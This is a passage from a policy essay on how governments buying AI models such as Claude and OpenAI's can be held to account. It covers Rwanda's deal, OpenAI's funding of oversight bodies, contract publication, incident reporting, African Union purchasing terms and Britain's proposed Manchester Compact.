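A sovereign government chooses its suppliers of vaccines, software and fighter aircraft without asking foreign campaigners. Many Rwandans might resent the idea that their ministry needs outside permission to use a tool that American companies buy with a credit card. Review also takes time. Rwanda aims to eliminate cervical cancer by 2027, and a nine-month review of a useful screening tool would leave some women undiagnosed. The OECD considers failing to adopt AI a risk too.

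This reply is a convincing argument against foreign vetoes, but a much weaker one against domestic scrutiny. A government's right to choose for its people is stronger when those people can find out what it chose and object. Paul Kagame won Rwanda's 2024 presidential election with 99% of the vote, so the opposition is unlikely to press his ministers for the text of the agreement. Publishing it would not delay the deployment. Prior review could be limited to uses that affect somebody's treatment, benefits or liberty, so teachers could start using the model at once.

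Rwanda already accepts outside conditions on some projects, such as its $200 million digital programme, which the World Bank and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank jointly fund. The World Bank sets social and environmental standards for what it finances, and people who think a project has harmed them can complain to an independent panel. Nothing public suggests that money from either bank pays for Claude, so those safeguards probably don't apply to it.

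### When the supplier trains the overseers

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced $5 million in training, technical support and credits for "democratic government oversight bodies". OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) also describes plans to test tools that let authorised reviewers examine the records behind an AI-assisted decision, including officials' inputs and the model's outputs. The overseers, not OpenAI, would keep control of the evidence and findings. The announcement names no country, so it is unclear whether bodies outside the United States will get any of the $5 million.

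Overseers need better tools because nobody can read all the traffic of a user as large as NATO. AI can help with this work. The OECD reports that Brazil's Alice system, which looks for fraud and errors in public purchasing, triggered 203 audits in 2023 and helped cut processing time from 400 days to eight.

Still, OpenAI would be training people to check its customers and, indirectly, its own product. Its trainers would probably be better at explaining how an official can misuse a model than why the ministry should not have bought it. An audit office that builds its methods around free credits will need a budget or more credits when those run out. A tool based on OpenAI's model may also have the same blind spots as the OpenAI model it is checking. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, objects more generally that industry leaders are gaining influence over the oversight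 of military technology in which they have a financial stake.

The Pentagon contracts contain a similar arrangement. According to an excerpt published by the AI Now Institute, they had the AI companies provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" about future models, including their own. The Pentagon should consult the companies, which know those models best, but it should consult others too.

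OpenAI promises that its oversight tools will work with other companies' models "where feasible", which would reduce the conflict of interest. Paying the money into an independent fund would be better still, because an audit office could then buy a competitor's model or hire more auditors. Only authorised officials will have access to the evidence and findings, so the initiative does not directly help journalists or affected people.

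### Proposals and whom they would bind

Published contracts would help almost every outsider. Since 2011, most public contracts in Slovakia have taken effect only after the government publishes them online. Such a rule binds the ministry directly and the developer indirectly, because neither can enforce an unpublished contract. The law would need exceptions for secret work, and it would have to cover memoranda and free offers, or it would miss Rwanda's deal and many others. Outsiders would also have to read the published contracts. In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, Poulson reports finding a $3.5 million contract that had been in an American procurement database without attracting attention.

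Shared incident reports would let one ministry learn from another's failures. The OECD runs a public incident monitor, but its entry on the Azure case, *Microsoft Cloud and AI Tools Used in Israeli Mass Surveillance* (2025), is an AI-generated summary of press coverage and adds little to it. A more useful system would require developers, hosts and state buyers to report what they know first-hand. A national law could require this of the ministry and any company operating in the country, but a developer abroad would usually have to agree to it by contract.

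Sofi proposes standard terms on model retirement and prices that would bind the developer and any cloud company involved. He thinks the African Union could introduce them through its existing AI strategy, without a new treaty. The Union cannot impose terms on Anthropic, but its 55 members could agree not to buy without them. Rwanda would be much more likely to get six months' notice that way than on its own. Sofi also proposes external review, which would require the state buyer to submit its plans before building essential services on a model.

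Britain's proposed Manchester Compact is the most ambitious of these ideas and the least settled. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement on four safeguards, which Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
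- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

Most of this concerns what developers do with powerful models. None of it would clearly let an auditor see a ministry's logs, or oblige a government to tell a claimant that AI contributed to the refusal of her claim. The Compact would come from the G20, whose agreements are political commitments by governments, so it would bind no developer until a country made it law. Britain intends to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Rwanda is not a G20 member and is represented there only through the African Union.

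Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which could help a small state that buys a model well before any agreement is reached. The Compact may take longer. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, dates the Manchester summit to November 2027, when Rwanda's three-year memorandum will be more than half over.
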